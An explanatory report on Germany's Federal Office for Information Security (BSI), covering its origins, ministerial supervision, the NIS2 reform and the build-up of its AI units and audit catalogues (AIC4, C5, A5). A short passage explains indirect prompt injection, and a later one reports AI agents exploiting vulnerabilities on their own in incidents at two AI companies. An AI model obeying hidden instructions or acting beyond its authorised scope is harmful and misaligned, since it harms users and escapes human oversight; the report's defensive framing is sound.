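# Germany's BSI: how its artificial intelligence security programme came about and is organised

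## What the BSI is and who directs it

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency. It defends the federal government's networks, warns the public about software flaws, certifies products and supervises the security of companies the country depends on. Its head office is in Bonn, and it falls under the Federal Ministry of the Interior (BMI). The BSI has also run a Centre of Excellence for artificial intelligence since 2019, and it has a part in the AI safety institute that Germany opened in August 2026. Its AI work comes under the same statute, budget and superiors as its cybersecurity work.

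### From cipher office to civilian agency

The BSI grew out of the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence agency. The BND's cipher department, the Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen, supplied German ministries and embassies with secure encryption and also worked on breaking other states' codes. Both jobs need the same mathematics, and the secrecy around them did little harm while the only customers were government offices. In the 1980s computers spread through companies and ordinary public offices, and many more organisations needed the protective side of this work. A manufacturer that wants a security certificate has to show the examiners how its product works internally, and few would willingly show this to an intelligence service.

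In 1989 the government widened the department's brief from ciphers to IT security in general. The Bundestag then made it a separate authority under the Interior Ministry, and the BSI began work in January 1991. Codebreaking stayed with the intelligence service. In *Mit Sicherheit* (2021), the BSI magazine issue marking the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Vice President Gerhard Schabhüser recalled that the internet was just starting at the time and that a mobile device was a telephone the size of a suitcase.

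The BSI Act (BSIG) sets out the agency's current tasks. Its oldest client is the federal administration, for which it runs a malware detection system with detectors on the government's networks. BSI's *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages* (2025), a written statement to the Bundestag's interior committee, explained that all the agency's own sensors were inside the government network and that it learned of attacks on companies only after the companies had discovered and assessed them.

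The agency also collects reports of security flaws, passes them to the manufacturers and warns the people affected. It writes minimum standards for federal bodies and publishes IT-Grundschutz, a method with a catalogue of baseline safeguards that companies also use.

Certification works in two stages. A private laboratory recognised by the BSI examines the product and writes a report, which BSI officials review before they issue a certificate. Sandro Amendola worked in such a laboratory for 25 years before he took over the BSI's certification directorate. Writing in the anniversary issue as a BSI official, he compared the officials' queries to deep drilling at the dentist's and credited pressure from certifiers with making smart card chips more resistant from one certification to the next.

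The BSI later began supervising critical operators, such as power suppliers and hospitals, and this part of its work has grown fastest. These operators must take security measures that match the state of the art. The IT Security Act 2.0, in force since 28 May 2021, extended this duty to other companies "of special public interest", made the BSI responsible for digital consumer protection and gave it stronger powers to detect security flaws.

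### What the NIS2 directive changed

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, requires member states to impose cybersecurity duties on a wide range of companies and public bodies. Germany missed the October 2024 deadline, and its first bill lapsed after the governing coalition broke up that November. A second bill passed in autumn 2025 and introduced a new BSI Act, dated 2 December 2025.

The largest change is in the number of entities covered. It rose from about 4,500 under the old act to roughly 29,500 under the new one, according to a BSI statement reprinted in Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025). These entities must register, manage their risks and report significant incidents, and the BSI supervises them and can impose fines. The same reform made the agency Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) for the federal administration, a role that gave a second ministry influence over the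 BSI.

The old section 1, as reproduced in lexmea's *BSIG (not in force)*, required the BSI to work "on the basis of scientific and technical findings" only in its tasks towards the federal ministries. The section now in force, in lexmea's *BSIG 2025*, applies that standard to all its tasks. This gives the agency a legal basis for resisting a politically convenient answer to a technical question, but it is still subject to instructions.

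Even after the reform, the BSI shares oversight of the energy sector with the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks and also leads enforcement of the EU AI Act in Germany. Under the 2025 bill, the security catalogues for energy companies needed the BSI's agreement, but only the BNetzA could review whether they were still up to date. The BSI asked the committee for the power to start such updates itself, carry out spot checks on operators and order repairs.

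### Size and internal structure

A president and a vice president lead the agency, supported by a management office. Below them, according to the BSI's *Organisation and structure*, are eight directorates-general, each with up to three sections, and below the sections are units (Referate), the smallest permanent divisions of a German federal authority. Two of these units deal with AI. In 2021 one directorate handled standardisation, certification and telecoms networks, another digitalisation and electronic identities, and a third business and society. Besides Bonn, the BSI has offices in Saarbrücken and Freital, near Dresden.

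The same web page gives a staff of about 1,552. It is undated but uses a name for the Interior Ministry that the ministry dropped in 2021, so the figure is at least five years old. Surf Wiki's *Federal Office for Information Security*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, lists 1,700 employees. It names Alexander Dobrindt, in office since May 2025, as the responsible minister, but the staff figure may well be older than the reference to him. Neither figure reflects hiring for the NIS2 tasks.

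The German government's draft of a further cybersecurity act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, dated 29 May 2026, provides for 21 additional BSI posts. The extra cost would rise to about €3 million a year by 2030, including €2.3 million for personnel. Under the same draft, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) would need 264 more people and the Federal Police 90.

### How the Interior Ministry directs the agency

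Section 1 of the BSI Act makes the BSI a higher federal authority "in the portfolio" of the Interior Ministry. In German administrative law, this places it under two kinds of supervision. Under legal supervision (Rechtsaufsicht), the ministry can step in when the agency breaks the law or exceeds its powers. Under technical supervision (Fachaufsicht), the ministry can also review the merits of the agency's decisions. It can ask for reports, set priorities, and instruct the agency to decide a particular case differently, even if the agency's own choice would have been lawful.

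Under the joint rules of procedure of the federal ministries, the BSI has to report to the Interior Ministry when it works with another ministry. Its president, Claudia Plattner, objected to this in a written statement to the Bundestag's interior committee in November 2024, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*. She argued that a neutral adviser to the whole government should not have to tell one ministry what it discusses with the others (Plattner, 2024).

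The Interior Minister also chooses who runs the agency. The Federal President signs the appointment, as for other senior federal officials, and the Bundestag has no vote. In October 2022 Interior Minister Nancy Faeser barred Arne Schönbohm, then the agency's president, from carrying out his duties. A satirical programme on the broadcaster ZDF had accused him of being too close to an association that counted a company with Russian links among its members. The ministry later closed its preliminary inquiry without opening disciplinary proceedings, by which time Schönbohm had become head of the federal academy for public administration. Schabhüser ran the agency until July 2023, when Plattner, previously head of information systems at the European Central Bank, took over. She was still president on 3 December 2026, according to the news item *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen*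 (2026).

Schönbohm lost the post within days and without a finding of misconduct, which is good evidence that the president depends heavily on the minister's confidence. It is weaker evidence that the minister controls the agency's technical work, because the dispute concerned his contacts and not any warning or certificate. Plattner's conduct suggests more independence. Sixteen months after taking office, she gave parliament fourteen pages of proposed changes to the government's bill, several of them aimed at reducing her own ministry's control over the agency.

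### The Digital Ministry's line since 2025

On 6 May 2025 the Chancellor created a Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) by decree. According to the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), its responsibilities had previously lain with several ministries and the Chancellery. The BSI remained under the Interior Ministry. In *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)*, the certification company GUTcert found this remarkable because the new ministry was to look after the cybersecurity of the federal administration.

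The Federal CISO role bridges that gap. The ministry's organisation chart of 1 May 2026 lists a "Federal CISO at BSI", with Plattner's name under it, outside the directorates-general (BMDS, 2026). This arrangement is close to the one the BSI proposed in its statement of October 2025, in which the head of the agency would hold the role, have a direct link to the responsible minister and coordinate security programmes for the whole administration. Plattner had argued a year earlier that a CISO in the Interior Ministry would cause friction, because authorities would check the BSI's requirements with the CISO before acting on them.

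The role involves more coordination than command. In the BSI's plan for a federal resilience programme, a steering group under the minister sets the strategy, and the Federal CISO chairs a team of the ministries' own security officers. Each ministry stays responsible for its own systems. The Digital Ministry has also kept some steering capacity, since the German version of its chart includes a separate staff office for "Steuerung der Cybersicherheit des Bundes" (steering of federal cybersecurity) (BMDS, 2026).

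The Interior Ministry holds the general power to instruct the BSI, including on warnings, certification, the handling of flaws and the supervision of companies. This power extends to personnel and money. The government draft of 2026 charges the BSI's new posts to the Interior Ministry's section of the federal budget (section 06), not to the Digital Ministry's (section 24). The Digital Ministry's line of instruction covers the security of the federal administration's own IT and runs through the BSI's president in her second role. However, an organisation chart is not a legal basis for instructions, and the two ministries' areas overlap on the defence of federal networks. If the two ministers disagreed there, the cabinet would have to decide, as Article 65 of the Basic Law provides for any dispute between ministers.

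The Digital Ministry's organisation chart includes a division for artificial intelligence and a Chief AI Officer for the federal administration, so the ministry makes a good part of the government's AI policy even though it is not the BSI's general superior.

### The argument over independence

Critics of the present arrangement point out that the Interior Ministry also oversees the BKA, the Federal Police and the domestic intelligence service. These agencies sometimes need to get into a suspect's phone or computer, and an unrepaired flaw is one way in, but the BSI wants every flaw closed. When someone reports a serious flaw, the same minister is responsible for the agency that would pass it to the manufacturer and for the agencies that might prefer to keep it open. Plattner wrote of an "existing conflict of interest" between public security and information security within the ministry's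 portfolio.

The BSI's concern is partly about trust. Its 2025 statement describes researchers who hesitate to report flaws because they suspect that the agency could withhold them, and who also fear prosecution under the computer crime laws. The agency does not give a figure for the reports it loses in this way. The ministry's power to order the agency to withhold a flaw is enough to create this suspicion, even if the ministry never uses it.

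The argument against independence is the principle of ministerial responsibility. A German minister answers to the Bundestag for everything in the portfolio, and can do so only with the power to correct it. If nobody could instruct an agency that fines companies and orders internet providers to redirect traffic, no elected politician could be held to account for how it used those powers. Plattner did not dispute this. She proposed keeping the BSI in the Interior Ministry's portfolio as an "independent higher federal authority", a status that in her view would preserve "a high degree of democratic legitimation". The ministry would draw up an annual work programme with the agency and report to the Bundestag every two years on its supervision of the agency and on each instruction it gave.

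Parliament came close to a solution of this kind. A draft clause would have given the BSI professional independence and had the ministry supervise it through yearly target agreements. In January 2025 Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the direction but wanted to see first whether the election would produce a digital ministry. That April, in a position paper on the new ministry, Bitkom (2025) suggested that where an agency fits no single ministry, several should share its technical supervision. The current Section 1 contains neither provision of the draft clause.

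The narrowest proposal, and the hardest to fault, is Plattner's request for one sentence in the act that would forbid any instruction to keep a flaw from the manufacturer. The BSI repeated the request in 2025. The ban would leave the minister in charge of everything else and remove the one order that people who report flaws fear. But the police and the intelligence services would lose any chance of using flaws that reach the state through the BSI.

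On 12 November 2026 the Bundestag voted on the cybersecurity act that the government had drafted in May. Hausding (2026), in *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, had announced the date of the vote on the parliament's website. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved the act the following week, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). The dpa report *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) lists the new powers for the BSI, the Federal Police and the BKA together, including reading, deleting and altering data on other people's systems.

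The government draft assigns intrusion of that kind to the two police forces, not the BSI. The BSI gets wider powers to have harmful traffic redirected, including orders to the registries and registrars that manage internet domains, which Plattner had requested in 2024. It also gets a clearer basis for sending response teams where attackers have planted back doors for later use. The agency thus remains defensive, but the police forces in the same portfolio now have a broader mandate to enter computers without their owners' knowledge, and therefore more reason to value unpatched flaws.

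## How the AI units were built up from 2018 to 2026

BSI staff were using AI before the agency had a unit for it, and had an early success with it in cryptography. The Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES) runs a contest in which teams try to extract secret keys from devices. They measure something physical, such as the power a chip draws while it encrypts, and look for traces of the key in the measurements instead of attacking the cipher's mathematics. Machine learning is good at finding such traces in noisy data. A BSI team using AI methods came first in two disciplines of the 2018 contest and won the whole contest in 2020, according to the BSI's web page *Artificial Intelligence*.

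The skill is directly useful in certification. A smart card chip should not be certified if a neural network can extract its key, so the BSI has to adjust its requirements whenever a new method makes such attacks easier.

Other teams at the agency tested particular systems, such as traffic-sign recognition software for self-driving cars, or studied general methods such as deep neural networks. The BSI still describes its AI work as spread over many teams, so a count of the staff in its AI units leaves out some of the people who deal with AI.

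### What the national AI strategy gave the BSI

On 18 July 2018 the federal government published a paper with thirteen goals for a national AI strategy. The eleventh was that IT systems using AI should be "equipped with a high level of IT security" (German Federal Government, 2018, English version), to protect the technology from manipulation and misuse and to prevent risks to public security. The government did not assign the goal to any agency.

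The full German text of the strategy (Bundesregierung, 2018) does not mention the BSI. It lists ZITiS, an office under the Interior Ministry that does research and development for the federal security agencies, as one of several bodies and projects with which the government would coordinate the strategy. A commentary in the journal of FIfF (2018), an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, concluded that the BSI was no longer being considered. ZITiS was new at the time and not yet fully operational.

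The paper also required each ministry to pay for its own measures out of its existing budget, so any AI work at the BSI would compete with the Interior Ministry's other plans.

The cabinet adopted the full strategy on 15 November 2018. According to the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the ministries for research, the economy and labour drafted it, so the BSI's ministry did not co-lead the work.

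The BSI got its first AI unit, TK 24 "Künstliche Intelligenz", on 15 April 2019, according to the Bundesregierung's (2019) reply to questions from the opposition party Die Linke. The unit covered the security of AI systems and the use of AI to improve IT security. The Interior Ministry oversaw this work as part of its technical supervision of cybersecurity research.

In November, the government published a progress report on the strategy, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (Bundesregierung, 2019). It listed the unit among its achievements and wrote that creating it had "bundled" the BSI's expertise, which suggests that the agency mostly regrouped people it already had. The government also wrote that the BSI had started work within its existing legal tasks, for instance on anomaly detection (spotting unusual activity that may point to an attack). It did not give a budget or the number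 of posts.

The strategy did give figures for other areas. The research ministry was to double its funding for AI research centres by 2022, and the government planned 100 new professorships. The research ministry had also chosen twelve projects on AI for IT security, with about €24 million in funding, so the new money for the BSI's subject went out as research grants from a ministry other than the BSI's own. Members of the Bundestag complained that the government had split the strategy's budget between twelve ministries, and asked what advantage it saw in this.

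In June 2020 the governing coalition raised planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. The Bundesregierung (2020) updated the strategy that December and intended the money mainly for supercomputers, data, research centres and regional AI clusters, but had not yet decided how to divide the additional €2 billion. In its passage on cybersecurity research, it relied on ZITiS and the Cyberagentur, a new federal agency that commissions research, and again left out the BSI.

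The update did, however, contain plans within the BSI's field. The government wanted use-specific IT security standards for AI systems, for example for those in critical infrastructure. It also wanted a central body to certify AI systems used by the security agencies, but did not name a candidate. It called for criteria to test AI systems for robustness, security, reliability, integrity, transparency, explainability, interpretability and non-discrimination.

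The BSI's website lists the same eight properties, in the same order, as the subject matter of its Centre of Excellence for AI, and adds only fairness and data quality. This is hardly a coincidence. The government took its list from a roadmap that the German standards bodies had prepared, and the BSI may have helped to write the list or adopted it later. Either way, the strategy's only documented contribution to the BSI between 2018 and 2020 was a list of topics, so any posts or money must have come through the Interior Ministry's ordinary budget.

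### The Centre of Excellence

In 2019 the BSI also set up the Centre of Excellence (Kompetenzzentrum Künstliche Intelligenz), because its usual way of certifying products does not work well for AI. Examiners can check conventional software against established standards, but these do not carry over to neural networks, whose behaviour comes more from training data than from a programmer's instructions. Auditors therefore need new criteria, methods and tools, and the Centre coordinates their development. An early result was AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI services in the cloud. The Centre is also the federal government's central point of contact on AI.

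In the same year, the BSI began working with VdTÜV, the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies, on requirements for AI in transport. Cars remained a large part of the programme. In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the BSI made AI the main theme of its magazine. Three of the six articles on the theme were about vehicles and one was about large language models.

### Why Saarbrücken

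On 14 June 2021 the BSI opened an office in Saarbrücken, the capital of Saarland, a small state on the French border. It planned 30 jobs there to expand its work on AI and the security of AI systems. According to the BSI's *Saarbrücken Office*, the agency chose the location because organisations and companies in Saarland already contribute to AI and IT security, and because exchange with neighbouring countries is easy from there.

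The BSI does not name these organisations, but the office's location suggests which they are. The office is on the campus of Saarland University, where the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also has a site. CISPA, a large national research centre for information security, grew out of the same university. Few other places in Germany have AI and information security research so close together.

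Recruitment probably mattered as much as research contacts. In its 2020 update, the government warned that it was becoming harder to establish AI research in places that did not already focus on it. It also cited a survey in which companies using AI had failed to fill 43 per cent of their AI vacancies in 2019. A federal agency tied to public sector pay scales is less able to compete for staff than many of these companies, but in Saarbrücken it can offer computer science graduates a job on their own campus.

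Raphael Zimmer, a mathematician with a doctorate, joined the BSI in 2017. In August 2021 he began to build a unit in Saarbrücken called "Sicherheit in der Künstlichen Intelligenz" (security in artificial intelligence), according to the biographical note printed with his *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*. The note describes the team's work on protecting AI systems as close to research. Protecting AI systems was also one of the two topics of the older unit, TK 24, but it is unclear whether the BSI moved that unit to Saarbrücken or dissolved it.

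### Two units and eight task fields

The most recent detailed account of the structure comes from a talk that Markus Kühn, an AI specialist at the BSI, gave in Linz on 5 November 2025. Kühn (2025) reported in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* that the Saarbrücken office had about 30 staff and two AI units. One was the unit for security in AI that Zimmer had started. The other, "Bewertungsverfahren und technische Unterstützung des Digitalen Verbraucherschutzes in der Künstlichen Intelligenz", dealt with assessment methods and technical support for digital consumer protection in AI. Kühn did not name the head of either unit or the directorate they belonged to.

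The consumer protection part goes back to the IT Security Act 2.0, which gave the BSI this task less than three weeks before the Saarbrücken office opened. A month after the act came into force, Schönbohm (2021), then the agency's president, listed consumer protection as one of five fields of AI work in *Sichere KI-Anwendungen für Deutschland*, presented at a symposium in Berlin. Kühn's talk listed eight fields.

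| Task field | What the work consists of | Listed since |
|---|---|---|
| IT security for AI | Studying new threats to AI systems and developing countermeasures | 2019 |
| IT security through AI | Using AI to prevent, detect and respond to cyberattacks | 2019 |
| Attacks by AI | Following AI-driven and AI-assisted methods of attack and developing countermeasures | 2021 |
| Standards for AI | Developing and evaluating test criteria, methods and tools | 2021 |
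| AI and digital consumer protection | Promoting secure and transparent AI in consumer products and helping consumers to judge AI systems | 2021 |
| Policy and strategy | Handling general AI policy and helping the BSI's management to develop its AI strategy | 2025 |
| Assessment methods | Studying techniques that make AI systems explainable and transparent | 2025 |
| International exchange | Working with partner countries, the EU and NATO, and taking part in expert committees | 2025 |

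The dates for 2019 refer to the topics of TK 24, those for 2021 to Schönbohm's list and those for 2025 to Kühn's.

The BSI added the last three fields after April 2024. That month its new president still presented the original five to a conference of Germany's digital ministers, in the slides *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (Plattner, 2024).

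The expansion from five fields to eight mainly gave separate names to work that the BSI had previously done under other headings. The agency had been involved in policy and international exchange for some time. It had served as the government's contact point for AI since 2019, and Kühn's examples of international cooperation begin in 2023. Assessment methods are the only technical addition, but Schönbohm had already named explainable and transparent systems as a goal in 2021, and test methods were part of the work on standards. The separate field for assessment does, however, match the name of the consumer protection unit.

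Schönbohm and Plattner both said the work on test criteria aimed to develop norms and standards for AI systems. Kühn's description of the same field omits this aim. He may only have wanted a shorter slide, since the field is still called "norms and standards for AI".

Plattner's slides also offer the best clue to how the Centre of Excellence relates to the two units. Schönbohm had shown the five fields under the heading "Artificial intelligence at the BSI". Plattner showed the same fields, with the same descriptions, under "Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence of the BSI". This suggests that the Centre is a name for all of the agency's AI work, not a third office with its own staff. But two slide headings are weak evidence, and the exact relation remains unknown. The website calls the Centre a coordinating body without explaining who runs it or who works there, and Kühn did not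 mention it.

### Staffing since the 2021 plan

More than four years after the Saarbrücken office opened, Kühn reported that it had about 30 staff, the number the BSI had planned for it in 2021. If the BSI has about 1,700 employees in all, less than 2 per cent of them work there.

Both figures are round and cover only one office, so they may leave out AI specialists the BSI hired in Bonn or Freital. However, the BSI put its AI units in Saarbrücken, and it planned the 30 jobs before large language models came into general use. The agency has since had to deal with attacks on chatbots, malicious code written with AI assistants and the use of language models in public offices, all of which Plattner covered in her 2024 presentation.

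She also told the ministers that qualified specialists were scarce and that the growing use of AI was increasing the need for them. Even so, she described further services the BSI could provide to the federal states, including security advice during AI projects, practical assessment methods and joint work on future standards. She noted that there was no legal framework for such permanent support. An office of 30 probably could not have met the demand on top of its existing work if the states had taken up the offer on a large scale.

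There is no sign that the two AI units grew in 2026. No newer staff figure for them has appeared, and their place among the BSI's directorates remains unclear. The 21 additional posts in the government's draft cybersecurity act of May 2026 came with the agency's new powers against cyberattacks, so they are little evidence of growth in the AI units.

The BSI has supplemented its small AI staff by working with agencies abroad. Kühn presented seven joint publications, on subjects from the secure development of AI systems to AI coding assistants. He named the lead agencies for three of them. British and American agencies led one, and the Australian and French cybersecurity agencies led the other two. Sharing the work lets the BSI contribute to more guidance than it could produce alone, but others often set the topic. Kühn ended his talk by appealing for more partners and asking whether staff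 might spend time at each other's agencies.

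## How AI work follows from the cybersecurity remit

The BSI began its AI work under its existing legal tasks, so each part of that work extends something the agency already did. It divides the subject into IT security for AI, IT security with AI, and attacks that use AI.

IT security for AI deals with attacks on AI systems. The attacks Plattner listed for the states' digital ministers in April 2024 include indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a language model that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. The agency has long responded to insecure products by writing requirements and having laboratories test against them. IT security for AI extends that work on standards and certification to a new kind of product.

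IT security with AI means using AI for defence. Software that has learned a network's normal traffic can flag a ministry computer that suddenly sends large files abroad at night. Such monitoring continues the BSI's defence of the federal networks, where it already runs detectors. The agency has also studied whether machine learning can improve static code analysis, which searches a program's source code for flaws without running it.

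The agency's work on attacks that use AI extends its threat warnings. Plattner's example was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. Coding assistants help the attacker write the malicious program, and language models then write personalised messages to spread it. AI also sorts the stolen data faster and can guide the victim through paying in cryptocurrency.

These fields overlap. The BSI's work on extracting keys from chips, for example, uses AI for attacks but serves certification.

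### C5 and what AIC4 adds to it

AIC4, the criteria catalogue for AI services in the cloud, is the best example of an old instrument adapted to AI. It builds on C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. A company that rents computing power or software over the internet cannot inspect the provider's data centre, so under C5 the provider hires an independent auditor to check its safeguards against public criteria and write a report for customers. The first edition, BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, already relied on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing accounts.

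The 2020 version of C5 has 121 criteria in 17 areas, according to Schönbohm. The catalogue is not binding, but other rules can make it so. Cloud providers in Germany's digital healthcare system need a type 2 report, as heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes. For a type 2 report, the auditor tests whether the safeguards worked over a period of time, whereas a type 1 report covers only their design on a given date.

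The BSI published its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021. According to Schönbohm, it contains 47 criteria in seven areas. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists these areas as security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. The criteria cover a service's development, testing and operation. According to AIC4, they set a baseline for services that use standard machine learning methods and improve with training data.

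AIC4 adds to the criteria in C5 without repeating them. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires the provider to manage its risks systematically. AIC4 criterion SR-02 builds on this requirement by adding that risk management must consider attacks specific to AI. A customer therefore usually needs both reports.

When the BSI wrote the criteria, it had in mind techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, which are used for tasks such as classifying images or processing language. It did not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This gap is larger now than in 2021 because developers of large language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

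### One AI service in an audit

Suppose an insurer wants to use a cloud service that sorts photographs of damaged cars by severity. The AIC4 catalogue is voluntary, so the provider first decides whether to be audited against it. The BSI suggests an audit if machine learning could affect the service's information security, or if customers can't judge their own risks without knowing how the provider uses it.

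The provider then chooses an auditor. In the catalogue, the BSI recommends qualifications for auditors but not particular firms. Accounting firms are an obvious choice because the method comes from their profession. KPMG promotes AIC4 to cloud providers as a way to demonstrate the security and robustness of their machine learning services.

In this case, the auditor would check whether the provider has considered attacks that extract training photographs from the model. Criterion DM-02 requires controls on who can access the training data. Under the robustness criteria, the provider must analyse what happens if the model handles inputs such as blurred or manipulated pictures badly, and take measures against this. Under EX-01 and EX-02, the provider analyses whether the service needs to be explainable. If it finds such a need, it must address it, and the auditor records the measures and their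 limits.

The resulting report describes the provider's processes and controls in detail. The insurer has to decide whether they are good enough for its purpose and bears any remaining risk. The BSI advises customers to request new reports regularly, for instance every year.

An AIC4 audit produces a report, not a certificate. The audit does not establish whether the provider processes personal data lawfully, and the report alone does not show that the model is accurate or robust enough for insurance claims. The BSI says it is an open question how far auditors can test robustness and explainability.

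The BSI's role in AIC4 ends with setting the criteria. Auditors do not notify the agency of AIC4 audits or send it their reports, so it would not notice a lenient auditor unless someone complained, and it cannot tell from the audits how many providers use the catalogue. Product certification, by contrast, ends with a review by BSI officials.

### C5:2026 and the new A5 framework

The BSI published a new version of C5 on 7 April 2026. It includes requirements from the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). Heise online also reports that it has more precise rules for containers (a way of packaging software), a chapter on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and a new structure with sub-criteria.

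The BSI does not appear to have adapted AIC4 to C5:2026. Its general AI page describes the AIC4 criteria as regularly revised, but in its answers to questions about the catalogue, the BSI says it has decided not to update them because international work on test criteria is still changing quickly. The second account is more convincing, since the BSI gives a reason for it and no later edition has appeared. Providers can probably still combine AIC4 with C5:2026, as the BSI allows its use with other comparable catalogues, but the auditor would have to match AIC4's references to the 2020 criteria with the new structure.

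The BSI has focused on other catalogues instead. In 2025 it published criteria for AI in the federal administration and in the financial sector, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025). A draft on the quality of training data contained 143 metrics and methods, according to heise online's *Data quality*.

In July 2026 the BSI released a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5, with comments due by 31 August. It keeps C5's audit method and the ISAE 3000 standard but is not restricted to the cloud. The first part is a basic module for any AI technology or application, according to *A5* (2026) by the security consultancy usd. usd writes that the BSI is offering criteria and a method for assessing trustworthy AI "for the first time", although AIC4 already did so. A5 looks like AIC4's successor, but the BSI has not said it will replace the older catalogue.

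### Auditable AI and traffic signs

An audit of processes does not show how a model behaves when its input changes. The BSI works on this problem with the TÜV association and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. According to the BSI, they hold a yearly workshop with international experts on how far auditors can examine AI in areas where failures endanger people. The organisers and speakers summarised the results in two white papers from 2021 and 2022, both called *Towards Auditable AI Systems*.

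Traffic-sign recognition makes a good test case because the correct answer is clear. A stop sign is still a stop sign in fog, under dirt or through a scratched camera lens, so testers can alter the image step by step and record when the system gets it wrong. This measures robustness against random changes, but separate tests are needed to measure resistance to an attacker who looks for the one small change that fools the system.

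The work has since reached GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. The database GlobalAutoRegs lists a BSI technical guideline on deriving and testing AI security requirements for cars among GRVA's January 2025 documents. The guideline proposes a procedure and does not bind manufacturers. In Germany, the TÜV organisations brought AI certification into regular operation in November 2026, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it).

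### Guidance written with partner agencies

The BSI publishes guidance for companies that will never order an audit, much of it jointly with foreign cybersecurity agencies. The joint publications that Kühn presented in 2025 are for different readers. The 2023 guidelines led by Britain and the United States are for developers and cover an AI system's life cycle. The Australian-led guidance of 2024 is for organisations that use AI. The publication led by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, analyses risks along the whole supply chain and includes checklists.

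The BSI and ANSSI also wrote recommendations for managers and developers on AI coding assistants. Another joint paper applies the "zero trust" principle, that no part of a system should trust another without checking, to language models. It sets out six design principles and advises against running such systems fully autonomously without human supervision. With its G7 partners, the BSI has worked on a software bill of materials for AI, which lists a system's components so that users can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects a model or data set they use.

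These papers do for AI what the agency's recommendations have long done for other software. None of them is binding.

### The threat assessment from 2024 to 2026

In spring 2024 the BSI published a research paper on how AI was changing cyberattacks. The paper found that criminals were using language models mainly to deceive people and to write malicious code. Plattner took the subject seriously but expected "no significant breakthroughs in the development of AI" in the near future, heise online's *BSI* reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that January of massive short-term problems, especially with ransomware, and heise online called the German assessment strikingly less alarmist.

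Plattner's forecast held for less than two years. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities in software. The BSI expected significant consequences, according to the dpa report *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The agency had not been able to test the model and relied on conversations with the developers.

That June the BSI joined a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expected new offensive capabilities within months, not years, according to Myra's *Trending Topics Cybersecurity* (2026). famesystems' *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026) reports that the BSI then issued its own security advisory in late June.

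PulseAugur's *German cybersecurity agency warns of AI risks for attackers* describes the advisory as a warning of a "structural advantage" for attackers. The phrase comes from an automatic summary of a social media post, so it may not be the BSI's own. But the BSI made much the same point in passages quoted in Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection* (2026), writing that "previously viable defense assumptions are coming under considerable pressure" and that attackers benefit particularly from speed, scale and automation.

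| Subject | BSI in spring 2024 | BSI in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | AI gives messages "unprecedented quality", so spelling mistakes no longer expose them | AI helps attackers run targeted campaigns that are hard to detect |
| Unknown flaws | AI does not yet find and exploit them on its own | AI uncovers more flaws, and attackers exploit some before a repair exists |
| Autonomous attacks | Tools that attack any system independently do not exist and are unlikely soon | Powerful models make partly autonomous attacks possible |

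Attackers have a structural advantage because defenders need longer to respond to an update. When a manufacturer releases one, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the update fixed, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Famesystems, an IT company, says this takes a few hours with AI. But a hospital has to test the update first and may have to wait for a maintenance window, even if AI can identify exactly what to install.

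In August 2026 the BSI and the domestic intelligence service warned again about automated attacks. By then, AI agents had exploited vulnerabilities on their own in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). These incidents went beyond the cautious outlook of 2024, though they did not show that an agent can break into every system.

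The agency's annual report followed on 19 November. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) raised the rating from "tense" to "tense to critical". Attackers now took an average of eight days to exploit a new flaw, the dpa story *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit* reported. A year earlier they had taken almost two months, according to mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026). Famesystems cites a different measure from the security company Mandiant, a median of minus seven days, which means that exploitation typically began a week before a fix was available.

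Mailbox, an email provider that sells secure communications, attributes much of the acceleration to AI. That is plausible, but the shorter average time does not show AI's share of the change. The BSI's new index of the overall situation rose by 50 per cent in a year, but it covers all kinds of threats, so it does not show how much of that rise is due to AI either.

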